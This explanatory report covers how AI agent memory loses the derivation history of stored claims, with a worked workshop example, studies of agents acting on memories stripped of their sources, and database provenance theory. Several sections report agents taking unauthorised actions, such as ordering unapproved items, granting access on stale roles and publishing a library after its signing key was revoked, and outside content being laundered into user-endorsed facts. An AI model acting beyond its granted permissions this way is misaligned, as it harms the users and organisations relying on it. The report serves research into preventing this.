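# Evaluating whether agent memory preserves the derivation history of stored claims

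## What is agent memory, and what is the derivation history of a stored claim?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a mailbox, a search engine or a database. Agent memory is the information an agent stores outside the model and reads back in later sessions. Much of it consists of short statements that a language model has written, such as a user's preference, the result of a check or a conclusion about a project. The derivation history, or provenance, of such a statement is the record of which sources it came from and how the agent combined them.

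An agent's memory can keep a claim but lose the record of how it was derived. In later sessions, the agent then treats the claim as a fact. This works for most questions, but not when somebody corrects a source, asks for its deletion, or wants to know why the agent acted as it did.

### From message to memory

A language model answers from the text in its context window, which has a fixed size, and by itself it keeps nothing from one session to the next. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger windows only postpone the problem, because months of conversation outgrow any window and a remark about diet can be buried under hours of talk about programming. The paper's system, also called Mem0, is a typical example of agent memory.

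Agent memory starts from the log, the raw record of messages, documents and tool results in order of arrival. Each item in the log is a log entry. The memory system Mem0 gives a language model each new pair of messages, typically one from the user and the assistant's reply, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages. The model extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. For each fact, the system searches its store for the ten memories closest in meaning by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). The model then compares the fact with those memories and picks one of four operations: add the fact, use it to extend an existing memory, delete a memory it contradicts, or change nothing. When a question comes later, the system searches by meaning again and puts the best matches into the prompt, and the model answers from them.

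A stored claim is a short statement that a memory system has written from the log or from earlier claims. Consolidation is the step in which a language model extracts, merges or rewrites stored claims. *RecMem* (2026) describes the common practice as eager, meaning that every incoming message triggers a model call, however little the message contains. Consolidation can also happen between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing memories, extracts patterns and restructures the store.

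A stored claim may have several layers of model-written text behind it, because retrieved memories go back into the prompts from which the model writes new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a run on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations used to test memory, in which the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue. Products differ in how much of the original text they keep. Among the systems that *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares, Supermemory keeps the chunk of source text behind a memory, while Memobase deletes its sources.

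### A workshop in Lisbon

In an invented example, an agent helps to organise a workshop in Lisbon. Its log has five relevant entries, and the agent has written two stored claims from them.

| Item | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | The user | The budget is 30,000 euros |
| e2 | Email from the venue | The hall holds 120 |
| e3 | Message from a colleague | "I think about 100 will come" |
| e4 | Catering quote | 22,000 euros, the only cost |
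| e5 | Registration tool | 95 final registrations |
| m1 | The agent, from e2 with either e3 or e5 | The hall is large enough |
| m2 | The agent, from m1, e1 and e4 | The workshop fits hall and budget |

The agent needs e2 for m1 because nothing else gives the size of the hall. Either of its two sources for the number of people is enough, because 100 and 95 are both below 120. The second claim also involves the money.

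Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan's survey of provenance in databases defines provenance as information about "the origins and the history of data in its life cycle" and uses "lineage" as a synonym. Here, lineage means only the flat set of all sources that contributed to a claim. The lineage of m1 is {e2, e3, e5}. It doesn't show that e3 and e5 can replace each other, which is the most useful fact about m1. A witness is a set of sources that is enough to support a claim, and it is minimal if removing any source would leave the claim unsupported. m1 has two minimal witnesses, {e2, e3} and {e2, e5}. Database theory has an exact notation for such combinations.

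The two witnesses also differ in standing, meaning who vouched for the information, in what role and how firmly. One contains a colleague's guess and the other a final count. A full derivation history of m1 would therefore record the sources, the fact that they are alternatives, and how firmly each was vouched for.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, describes a memory record as eight fields. These include the content, the chain of sources and transformations that produced the record, the authority behind it, and a link to the decisions it has influenced. It reports that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

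### When the venue corrects its figure

Suppose the memory holds only the texts of m1 and m2. Someone asks whether the hall is large enough, or whether the workshop can go ahead as planned. The agent retrieves the right sentence and correctly answers yes. More questions of this kind would not reveal any fault.

The venue then writes again to say that it miscounted and the hall holds fewer than 120 people. If the new figure is 110, m1 still holds. At 98, m1 holds for the number of registrations but not for the colleague's guess. At 90, m1 fails for both, and m2 fails too. The agent cannot tell these cases apart, because neither stored sentence gives the number of participants or indicates that two sources each gave one. It can keep both claims and risk overcrowding the hall. It can delete both, but it would then lose a conclusion that may still be right, as well as the finding that the money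 suffices, which has nothing to do with the hall. Or it can search the log, if the log still exists, for anything relevant.

With the derivation history, the agent can quickly find the claims that the correction affects. The correction changes e2, both witnesses of m1 contain e2, and m2 depends on m1. The agent compares the new capacity with the 95 registrations, rewrites the two claims if necessary and leaves e1 and e4 unchanged. If the colleague had taken back the guess instead, neither claim would have needed to change, because e5 supports m1 without the guess. Both events are examples of withdrawal, which is the retraction, correction or deletion of a source after an agent has derived claims from it.

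Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, examined this either-or pattern in a simulated supply-chain assistant. When they corrected a source fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from it became wrong. An agent that deleted all of them would discard roughly three sound conclusions for each bad one.

In the Lisbon example, a search by meaning might still connect the venue's email to m1, since both mention the hall. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no such overlap. In one of its simulated histories, an assistant checks a software library, the AI model that the library uses and the cryptographic key that signs the model. All three pass, and the memory records the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that,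 the user asks the assistant to publish the library, and the assistant does so because of its stored verdict. That verdict was true when the assistant recorded it. The assistant had nothing to connect the revocation to the request, because the user mentioned only the key in the first and only the library in the second.

A more capable model would not have helped, as Wang and colleagues argue. If two memories differ only in whether they record the key's revocation, an agent asked to publish the library retrieves the same records from both, none of them about the key, and so makes the same decision. Whether it publishes the library or holds it back, it is wrong in one of the two cases. Its only safe option is to run the check again, which the memory was meant to make unnecessary. This argument applies to memories that return their records exactly as stored. A system that has recorded what each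 verdict rests on can trace the effect of the revocation from the key to the library before the agent reads anything.

Common memory systems do not trace the derivation history of stored claims. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Mem0 destroys the chain of evidence when it overwrites or deletes a conflicting memory. Zep fares better. It stores facts as links in a graph and records the period in which each one held, but it treats each link separately, so if a deadline changes, the meetings and team assignments that depended on it stay unchanged.

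*PACMI* (2026) describes itself as a truth maintenance system, a classical type of AI program that tracks which conclusions depend on which premises and retracts a conclusion when a premise fails. Those programs worked with formal statements, but the premises and conclusions in agent memory are in ordinary language, so someone must first identify the dependencies. PACMI's benchmark takes them from human or other prior annotation and leaves finding them in raw text to future work.

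### Four questions about one claim

We can ask four separate questions about m1: whether it is true, whether the agent can recall it, whether the log supported it when the agent wrote it, and whether the memory still records that support. The Lisbon example shows that these questions can have different answers.

If the venue's first email contained a typing error, m1 may be false even though the agent recalls it easily, the log supported it and the memory lists the right sources. If the agent had written m1 right after reading e2, before anyone had mentioned a number of participants, m1 would have been unsupported at the time but still turned out true. In the memory that holds only texts, m1 is true and easy to recall, and it was well supported, but the record of that support is gone. Provenance loss occurs when a claim survives in memory but part of its derivation history is missing or wrong,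 as it is here. It also occurs, less visibly, when a memory names e2 as the source of m1 but omits e3 and e5.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, distinguish recall, whether an agent can retrieve a memory later, from support, whether the history available when the memory was written supports its full meaning. They examine support first. The memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, for the job, and for the claim that the job caused the move. A log that mentions the move in one place and the job in another does not establish the causal claim. Liu and Zhao also distinguish a memory that lacks support from one whose citations omit part of its support. Telling them apart requires a verifier, a model or procedure that judges whether given sources support a claim, and verifiers make mistakes.

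A trace of the agent's activity may not be a derivation history, because it can include inputs that don't support the stored claim. The catering quote, e4, may well have been in the prompt when the agent wrote m1, so a complete record of that model call would list e4 among the inputs, although e4 has no bearing on the size of the hall. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates influence from support for this reason. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The paper concludes that if a system stores a memory without its sources and the transformation that produced it, later checks can examine only the surface of the text.

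Recall has had by far the most attention of the four questions. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 of the 435 works deal with retrieval, while only 27 offer a way to roll back state or decisions affected by a bad record.

### Deletion, audit and trust

The history is useful for deletion as well as correction, and ordinary users already run into the problem of deletion. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a piece of information, a user has to trace it by hand, deleting both the chat and the memory and also checking the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If a copy is missed, the information can stay in use. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile may remain active after the conversation behind it has disappeared. *Forget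 the Lineage* reports, from a reading of the code of Mem0's version 2.2.1, that it writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table, where no user would look.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) outlines a system that records which messages went into each summary and, when the user deletes one of them, regenerates the summary from the rest. In the Lisbon example, a request to delete the colleague's message would lead the agent to m1 in the same way. The agent would then check whether the wording of m1 reveals anything from the deleted message, which it does not, and whether the claim still has support, which e5 provides. Deletion requires more than correction does because a true, well-supported claim can still repeat what someone wanted removed.

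Some products already keep part of the record that an audit needs. In Anthropic's service for hosted agents, memories are text files that the agent reads and edits, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change creates a permanent version. Its announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, adds that the log of changes shows which agent and session a memory came from, and that developers can return to an earlier version. An auditor can therefore learn who wrote m1 and when. But if all five Lisbon entries had arrived in one session, the log would give m1 and m2 the same origin, and the auditor could not tell from that origin that the catering quote matters to m2 but not to m1.

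The last use is deciding how far to rely on a claim that nobody has challenged. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, includes this use in its definition of provenance. *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines it as information about the things, activities and people behind a piece of data that helps to judge the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Cheney and colleagues mention that in September 2008 Google News promoted an undated article about United Airlines' near bankruptcy, and readers could not tell from the text whether it was current. The sentence "the hall is large enough" likewise does not show whether it can still be relied on. Suppose the organisers discover that the registration tool had exported the wrong event, and they withdraw e5. The text of m1 stays the same and the claim still has a witness, but the number of participants now depends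 on one colleague's "I think". An agent that can see this has reason to ask for a new count before it signs the contract for the hall.

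## What is lost when conversations become stored facts, and does it change what agents do?

If a colleague writes "I think about 100 will come", an agent can treat the number as a guess only if its memory still records that it was one. Consolidation could turn the message into "About 100 people will come", which keeps the number but loses the speaker and the doubt. In the summer of 2026, two studies measured how language models make such changes and whether the changes affect what an agent does next. Their findings seem to conflict on whether agents use information about sources at all.

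### The same claim from different speakers

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of conversation histories. The two histories in each pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, and differ only in who made the claim. For example, in one pair a customer asks an airline's assistant about the cancellation policy. In the first history, the customer adds that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the customer mentions no city, but the policy lookup returns text that includes a third-party report that the customer's home city is Asterhaven, and the customer never confirms it.

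A later request depends on the home city without naming it, so the agent must take the city from memory. The agent should use the city if the customer stated it, but ask first if only the third party did. A memory that reads "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases no longer records who stated it, even if the claim is true. Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse, meaning that the stored claim has more authority than its source gave it.

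The pairs combine each of 50 customer-service histories, involving airlines, shops and telecoms companies, with seven kinds of unjustified upgrade. For example, a third party's report can become a fact about the user, an outside procedure can become a standing rule, and an assistant's suggestion can become the user's decision. Under the benchmark's policy, the user's statements can authorise an action, but the assistant's statements and the contents of tool results can't do so without the user's approval. Because the policy concerns permission rather than truth, a calendar tool may be a good source for the fact that Tuesday is free, but it can't establish that the user wants a meeting then.

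Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on each of seven models, for a total of 49 configurations. They adapted five sets from memory products (two from Mem0 and one each from LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) and wrote the other two themselves. They ran the instructions in a common test program rather than inside the products, so the results reflect the instructions and models more than any product. Another model judged whether each memory left the claim out, kept it with its source, or presented it as an established fact.

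Models made unjustified upgrades in 48 of the 49 configurations. On average, they upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not made, kept 8.2% with their source, and left out 74.0%, so about two-thirds of the claims they stored lost their source. They upgraded third-party reports about the user most often, at 39.1%. They turned a tool's observation into the user's intention in only 2.4% of cases, mostly because they rarely stored such observations.

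The one configuration without upgrades combined the older Mem0 instructions with GPT-5.5. It stored 184 of the 350 claims that users made but none of the 350 that came from someone else, so it had no third-party claims to upgrade. Leaving out third-party claims may be sensible for a customer-service agent, but it doesn't show that the model can store a third party's report as a report. An agent that has to remember a colleague's estimate or a supplier's quote needs that ability.

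To separate the two effects, the researchers marked the claim in each history and told the models to store it. Storage of claims from other speakers rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. They then also told the models to preserve who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The models stored almost as many of the claims (82.5%), but upgrades fell to 9.9%.

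The paper concludes that the main weakness lies in the underlying models, but its figures only partly support this. With the claim marked, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 56.3% of cases, but only 0.6% with the extra instruction, so it could preserve sources very well when told to. GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7% with the instruction.

The 17.8% figure depends on a model's judgement. To check it, the researchers had a second model judge 8,686 cases, many of them deliberately difficult, and a third judge the disagreements. Using the majority view would raise the average only to 18.0%. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on different data. On one set of tasks, models without instructions to track trust rewrote outside content as apparent user history, or something equally authoritative, in at least 95.8% of cases.

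### Permissions that change over time

AuthMem-Bench has the model write each memory once, from a complete history. Most agents instead update their memory as messages arrive, which can be much worse. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests seven models on histories in which people grant, narrow and revoke permissions. In its procurement example, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then later narrows this to lunches. An accounting record, which has no authority over permissions, then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent adds the wider category to its memory and orders refreshments that nobody approved.

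Agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the models wrote a structured memory from the whole history at once, and 27.7% when the models saw only the previous memory and the newest messages. The structured memories contained source identifiers in both cases, so including a source field did not prevent the error. The agents followed what their memories recorded. Once a memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, agents carried it out in 99.0% of trials, and replacing the faulty memory with a correct one almost eliminated the problem.

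Rebuilding the memory from the full message log after every three blocks of messages reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3%, but two more updates after a rebuild could bring the errors back. Rebuilding is possible only if the log still exists.

### What agents do without the source

A careful agent might recover from a missing source. To test this, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a prewritten memory and the later request, varying only how the memory presented the claim. An agent succeeded if its first action was the exact tool call the request required. Making the same call when the user had never supplied the information counted as an unauthorised action.

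| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
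| The claim, labelled "unendorsed" in every case | 5.1% | 5.1% |

With the claim alone, agents acted about equally often whether or not they had permission, because the two memories were identical. The warning halved both rates, making agents more hesitant but no better at telling good memories from bad ones. Naming the source in the sentence helped a little. Only the labels sharply reduced unauthorised actions without reducing authorised ones. They worked poorly for GPT-5.4 mini, which still acted without permission in 33.1% of cases when the label accompanied the bare claim.

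These labels were correct by design, but in a final experiment the researchers had a model produce them. Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote the memories. While the conversation was still available, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each memory came from, and a fixed rule turned the speaker's role into a label that stayed with the memory. Gemini then acted on the memories. Without labels, it took 59 unauthorised actions in 350 cases (16.9%). With labels, it took none, and it completed 140 authorised tasks instead of 139. On the 70 pairs that the researchers had not used to choose the models, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none.

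The starting rate of 16.9% is lower than 50.3% because the memory contained the claim in only 139 of the 350 cases. The zero is also uncertain because the 350 cases come from 50 underlying histories and the researchers ran each case once. Their 95% interval for the true rate extends to 7.1%. The method also assigns a single source message to each memory, which works for a fact like a home city. But the claim that the Lisbon hall is large enough depends on two sources together, so naming only one would misrepresent its derivation even if the label were right.

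### A true remark that goes out of date

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines a failure that can occur without an attacker or an untruthful source. In its constructed conversations, somebody mentions in passing that an employee, Alice, has become an administrator. The remark is true at the time, but Alice later loses the role in a session that the memory system never receives. An agent then uses the stored memory to decide which of Alice's access requests to grant.

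Kwon ran the conversations through two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. Both stored a flat statement that Alice had been promoted and was handling software releases. The agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests with Mem0's memory and 75% with LangMem's. When the conversation itself included the revocation, both products updated the memory, and the agent granted none.

These percentages come from only 16 requests per condition, four in each of four conversations, and amount to 11 and 12 wrong grants. All the requests used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kwon presents the rates as exact descriptions of constructed scenarios, which do not show how often the failure happens in practice.

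The memory system never received the revocation, so the agent could not have learned of it from better provenance. But better provenance could have shown that the only evidence for Alice's role was one passing remark, made on a certain date, and an agent could take that as a reason to check. Most of Kwon's other experiments examine whether agents do so.

One paper compared Mem0 and LangMem with a store that keeps every message word for word. Both products turned all of Kwon's test remarks into plain statements about Alice's role, without the speaker, while the word-for-word store kept the remarks unchanged. The paper describes this as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but the test remarks it prints are casual and contain no hedges such as "probably". The products mainly removed the speaker and the offhand setting. A smaller test with Zep gives clearer evidence of lost doubt. Across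 twelve invented people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it turned a rumour of a promotion into one for eleven of them.

Storing the original remark word for word protected only one of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to decide on the basis of the remark and escalated the requests. The other four granted access, just as they had with the rewritten memory.

Kwon next put the claim about Alice directly into the prompt in seven wordings, and compared five models on 72 requests each. When the claim was stated plainly, each model wrongly granted 81% of requests, an identical figure because it reflects the mix of requests. Adding that a user had stated the claim changed almost nothing, except with Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrongly granted only 47%. Attributing the claim to an official system changed nothing. When the claim was worded with "probably", the two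 Claude models granted no requests, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. In a second task, where agents approved expenses against a budget, naming a source again made little difference.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a sentence sounds and ignore where the claim came from. Unlike other cautious wording, "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models, which treated it exactly like a plain statement even though it signals that a claim is second-hand. The written reasons for the decisions differed more than the decisions did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 never mentioned it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

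Warnings did not reliably prevent wrong grants. A note that the stored role was unverified reduced them from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5. An instruction not to trust the memory, and to escalate any decision that depended on it, stopped wrong grants, but it also made every model escalate every request when the memory was correct.

Agents made good decisions when they could compare the memory with another source. Kwon gave three models access to a staff directory that listed Alice's current role and told them to check the memory against it. All three decided every request correctly, and none escalated. The directory was always right in this test, so the result does not show what happens when the second source is out of date.

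Telling the memory writer to keep any hedge or attribution from the original message also helped. When Kwon did this, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that were originally firm.

### When source information changes a decision

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Naming the source inside a sentence had little or no effect in Kwon's tests and reduced unauthorised actions only from 50.3% to 40.5% in AuthMem-Bench. In both studies, when general warnings worked, they suppressed right actions as well as wrong ones. The difference is that the labels in AuthMem-Bench had a strong effect, and Kwon tested nothing equivalent.

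Whenever Zhan and colleagues attached labels, the prompt explained what each label allowed, including that the agent needs the user's confirmation before it uses an "unendorsed" claim to fill in a protected detail. Kwon's phrase "a user states" identifies a source, but the agent has to guess whether a user's word is enough to establish somebody's access rights. The note "unverified" expresses doubt but doesn't specify what the agent should do. When Kwon told agents to escalate, they obeyed, but the instruction failed because it was the same for good and bad memories, like the AuthMem-Bench condition that labelled everything "unendorsed".

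The label's format may therefore matter less than the instruction explaining it, but the experiments cannot show whether it does. Neither study tested labels without an explanation, or sources named in ordinary sentences together with a precise rule about which sources count. AuthMem-Bench told agents in every condition that memory may fill gaps only as far as its presentation allows, but this vague rule achieved little on its own.

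The tasks also differ in what determines the right answer. In AuthMem-Bench, it is the source alone, so an agent that understands the policy needs only the source to answer correctly. In Kwon's access task, the right answer depends on Alice's actual role. The source of a remark can make a role more or less likely, so an agent can reasonably hesitate over a rumour, but it can't determine her role from the source label.

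*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) helps explain the rest of the disagreement, because it tested six newer models on the same work. The agents handled simulated office tasks over 60 sessions, and some of the outside documents they read contained false details. Each memory was labeled trusted or untrusted and included the names of its sources. With these labels visible, false details led to wrong actions in at most 1% of cases on four models, but in 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama 4 Maverick. When no trusted memory was available, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never acted on an untrusted one in 566 cases, whereas Llama 4 Maverick did so in 347 of 349. Whether agents use source information depends heavily on the model, so a study of only one or two models could easily have reached either conclusion.

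The models behaved much more alike when they had an alternative. In all 990 cases where a model was given both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one, it chose the trusted one, even when the model was Llama 4 Maverick. This matches Kwon's result with the staff directory and suggests that many agents can rank sources but act on a poor one if they have nothing else.

A second source helps only if the agent ranks the two correctly. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studied four small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When an outdated memory was the only source, the models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. When the prompt also contained the current value, all but the smallest ignored a plain outdated note. Giving the note a later date than the current value made the two larger models 52 and 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, on average. An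 official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points across the four models. At least in models of this size, a wrong date in memory can do more harm than a wrong source.

Labels also lead agents to ask users more questions, partly because of consolidation. In Motwani's tests, merging a user's own statement with an untrusted memory on the same topic produced a single memory with the untrusted label and an expiry date. The agent then asked the user again. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 55 of 130 exchanges with the user concerned a detail that the user had already given. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories apart solved this. When the surrounding software then also enforced the labels, the agent needed one question or confirmation for each legitimate outside fact before it could rely on that fact. These figures assume a simulated user who always knows the answer.

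Models vary in how much they use sources. An agent that ignores sources will make the same decisions whether its memory has kept or lost them, so unchanged behaviour does not show that the record is intact, and a test has to inspect the record as well.

### A merge step that dropped the record

Ordinary code can lose provenance too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system IBM uses in its agent products. The system extracts short lessons from an agent's past tasks, merges similar ones into guidelines, and records how many lessons went into each guideline. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

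The count matters because the system can use it to choose which guidelines the agent receives. An early version of the merge step rebuilt each guideline's attached information from a fixed list of fields. The count and a tag that another team relied on were not on the list, so they disappeared, along with everything else not listed, without an error message. A separate bug counted a lesson twice whenever the language model repeated that lesson's number during a merge. An automated code reviewer found the double counting before any person did.

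Jayaram and colleagues responded with a conservation check. The counts of all guidelines after a merge must add up to the number of lessons before it, so a missing count makes the total too low and a lesson counted twice makes it too high. The software reports both totals, a regression test checks that later code changes don't break the rule, and any lesson the model omits passes through unmerged. They recommend the same treatment for every field that a later stage uses to rank memories.

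The check is easy to run and needs no verifier, but it protects only the number of sources and doesn't test whether they were right. One guideline with a high count was to stop reading a list once a page had fewer entries than the page limit. An agent assumed a limit of 20 when pages held only 5 entries by default, so it stopped after the first page. Many tasks had produced the same faulty lesson. The count also doesn't show which sources a claim came from. In the Lisbon example, a memory that recorded three sources for the claim about the hall would pass even if it listed the catering quote instead of the final registrations.

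## How do databases describe and test where a result came from?

People who use databases also need to know which sources a result came from, and whether it needs all of them. A query, or precise request for data, can combine rows from several tables into one new row, and nothing in the new row shows where it came from. Since the 1990s, database researchers have developed exact ways to describe a result's origin, and tests that work even if nobody can see how the query produced the result. Both are useful for agent memory, although a language model may combine its sources in ways that nobody has written down, while a query follows fixed rules.

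### Four descriptions of one result

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares the main ways to describe where a result came from. Its example is an invented travel portal's database, which has a table of agencies and a table of the tours they offer.

| Row | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, phone 831-3000 |
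| t3 | Tours | BayTours, San Francisco, cable car, $50 |
| t4 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, bus, $100 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |
| t8 | Tours | HarborCruz, Carmel, train, $90 |

One query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. To answer it, the database joins the two tables, pairing each agency with its tours. It then keeps only the boat tours and drops every column except the name and phone number. The result has one row for each of two agencies, although one of them, BayTours, offers two boat tours.

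The lineage of the BayTours row is {t1, t5, t6}, the agency's own entry and its two boat tours. This set alone does not show whether BayTours would drop out of the result if it cancelled the Monterey tour.

Why-provenance lists each alternative separately. For BayTours it is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}, a set of two witnesses. The agency therefore stays in the result as long as it offers either tour. Even the whole database counts as a witness, and the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance therefore includes only the witnesses that match a way of carrying out the query, and every other witness contains one of these.

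How-provenance turns the witnesses into a polynomial, here t1·t5 + t1·t6, where multiplication means joint use and addition means alternatives. A second query returns every city with a tour and the phone number to call, counting each agency as offering tours in its home city. The row with San Francisco and BayTours' number has the polynomial t1·(t1 + t3), or t1² + t1·t3. In the first term, the query uses t1 twice, once for the phone number and once for the home city. In the second, it uses t1 with the cable car tour. The why-provenance of the same row, {{t1}, {t1, t3}}, does not show that one derivation used t1 twice.

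Where-provenance traces each value to the cell it was copied from. In the boat query, the phone number 415-1200 and the name are copied from the phone and name cells in t1. This helps someone correct a wrong phone number. But where-provenance omits the boat tours, although BayTours would not be in the result without one. The polynomial, by contrast, covers whole rows but doesn't show which cell a value came from.

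Even the polynomial omits the condition that the tour must be by boat. When a query filters rows, it multiplies each row's polynomial by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails, and multiplying by 1 leaves the polynomial unchanged. The term t1·t5 shows that the result used t5, but not that t5 passed the filter because of the word "boat".

*A Core Calculus for Provenance* (Acar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2013) gives a general criterion for whether a description contains enough to answer a question: no two computations may have the same description but different answers. Lineage fails this criterion when the question is whether cancelling the Monterey tour would remove BayTours from the result. If another query asks for agencies with boat tours to both Santa Cruz and Monterey, BayTours again has the lineage {t1, t5, t6}, but now the cancellation would remove it. Wang and colleagues' argument about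 the revoked key works the same way.

### When equivalent queries have different provenance

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. Database software often replaces a query with an equivalent one that runs faster, so a description of a result's origin should ideally stay the same after the replacement, but most descriptions don't.

Suppose a table has three rows, r1 = (1, 2), r2 = (1, 3) and r3 = (4, 2). One query returns every row. Another returns every row whose first value matches that of some row in the table. Every row matches itself, so both queries always return the whole table. But the polynomial of the row (1, 2) is r1 under the first query and r1² + r1·r2 under the second, because the second query also matches r1 with r2. The why-provenance changes from {{r1}} to {{r1}, {r1, r2}}, and the lineage gains r2.

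The minimal witnesses don't change. Under both queries, the only minimal witness of (1, 2) is {r1}, since {r1, r2} contains a row that the result doesn't need. Cheney and colleagues prove that minimal witnesses are the same for all equivalent queries built from filtering, joining, merging, renaming and dropping columns. This holds because whether a set of rows produces a result depends only on what the query returns, and equivalent queries return the same thing. The proof also shows that one can find all minimal witnesses by deleting every set in the why-provenance that contains another. However, one can't reconstruct the lineage or the full why-provenance from the minimal witnesses.

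Where-provenance also depends on how a query is written. If the boat query takes the agency's name from the table of tours rather than the table of agencies, "BayTours" comes from t5 and t6 instead of t1. DBNotes, a system that carries users' notes along with the data, can avoid this dependence by attaching to each value the notes from every cell that any equivalent version of the query would have copied. There are infinitely many equivalent versions, but a finite set of them is enough to cover all the cells.

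Agents also reach the same conclusion in different ways. One might consult the colleague's guess and the final registrations separately, while another also compares them and records {e2, e3, e5} as a third witness for the claim about the hall. The third witness is valid but adds no support, since each of the other two is enough on its own. A test that requires identical records would treat the extra witness as an error, which comparing minimal witnesses avoids.

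### The Lisbon log as a formula

In the Lisbon example, the claim m1 (the hall is large enough) needs the venue's capacity, e2, and one of two numbers of participants, e3 or e5. The claim m2 (the workshop fits hall and budget) needs m1, the budget, e1, and the catering quote, e4. As polynomials:

m1 = e2·e3 + e2·e5 = e2·(e3 + e5)

m2 = e1·e4·m1 = e1·e2·e4·(e3 + e5)

The second line replaces m1 with its own formula, so m2 refers only to log entries. The same substitution works through any number of layers of stored claims, as long as each layer has a formula.

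To see the effect of withdrawing a source, we set it to zero. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so every witness that contains the source disappears, and the others remain.

| Withdrawn | What remains of m1 | What remains of m2 |
|---|---|---|
| e1 or e4 | e2·(e3 + e5) | 0 |
| e2 | 0 | 0 |
| e3 | e2·e5 | e1·e2·e4·e5 |
| e5 | e2·e3 | e1·e2·e3·e4 |
| e3 and e5 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means the claim has no recorded support left, although it may still be true. These outcomes could serve as an answer key for scoring an agent after a withdrawal.

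The reverse question, what to withdraw so that a conclusion loses its support, is harder. The withdrawals must break every one of the conclusion's minimal witnesses, and there may be several ways to do so. Withdrawing either e1 or e2 removes m2, but withdrawing e2 also removes m1. Cheney and colleagues report that deciding whether one can remove a result without losing any other is NP-hard for queries that both join tables and merge rows, so the search can become very slow on large databases.

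The polynomials also work with values other than zero, as long as the values form a commutative semiring. This means they can be added and multiplied, and in both operations order and grouping don't matter. Multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction need not exist. These rules suit databases because they follow from the laws that joining and merging already obey in ordinary tables. With "true" and "false" as values, the formula shows whether a result exists. With whole numbers, it counts derivations, so setting all five Lisbon entries to 1 gives two derivations for each claim.

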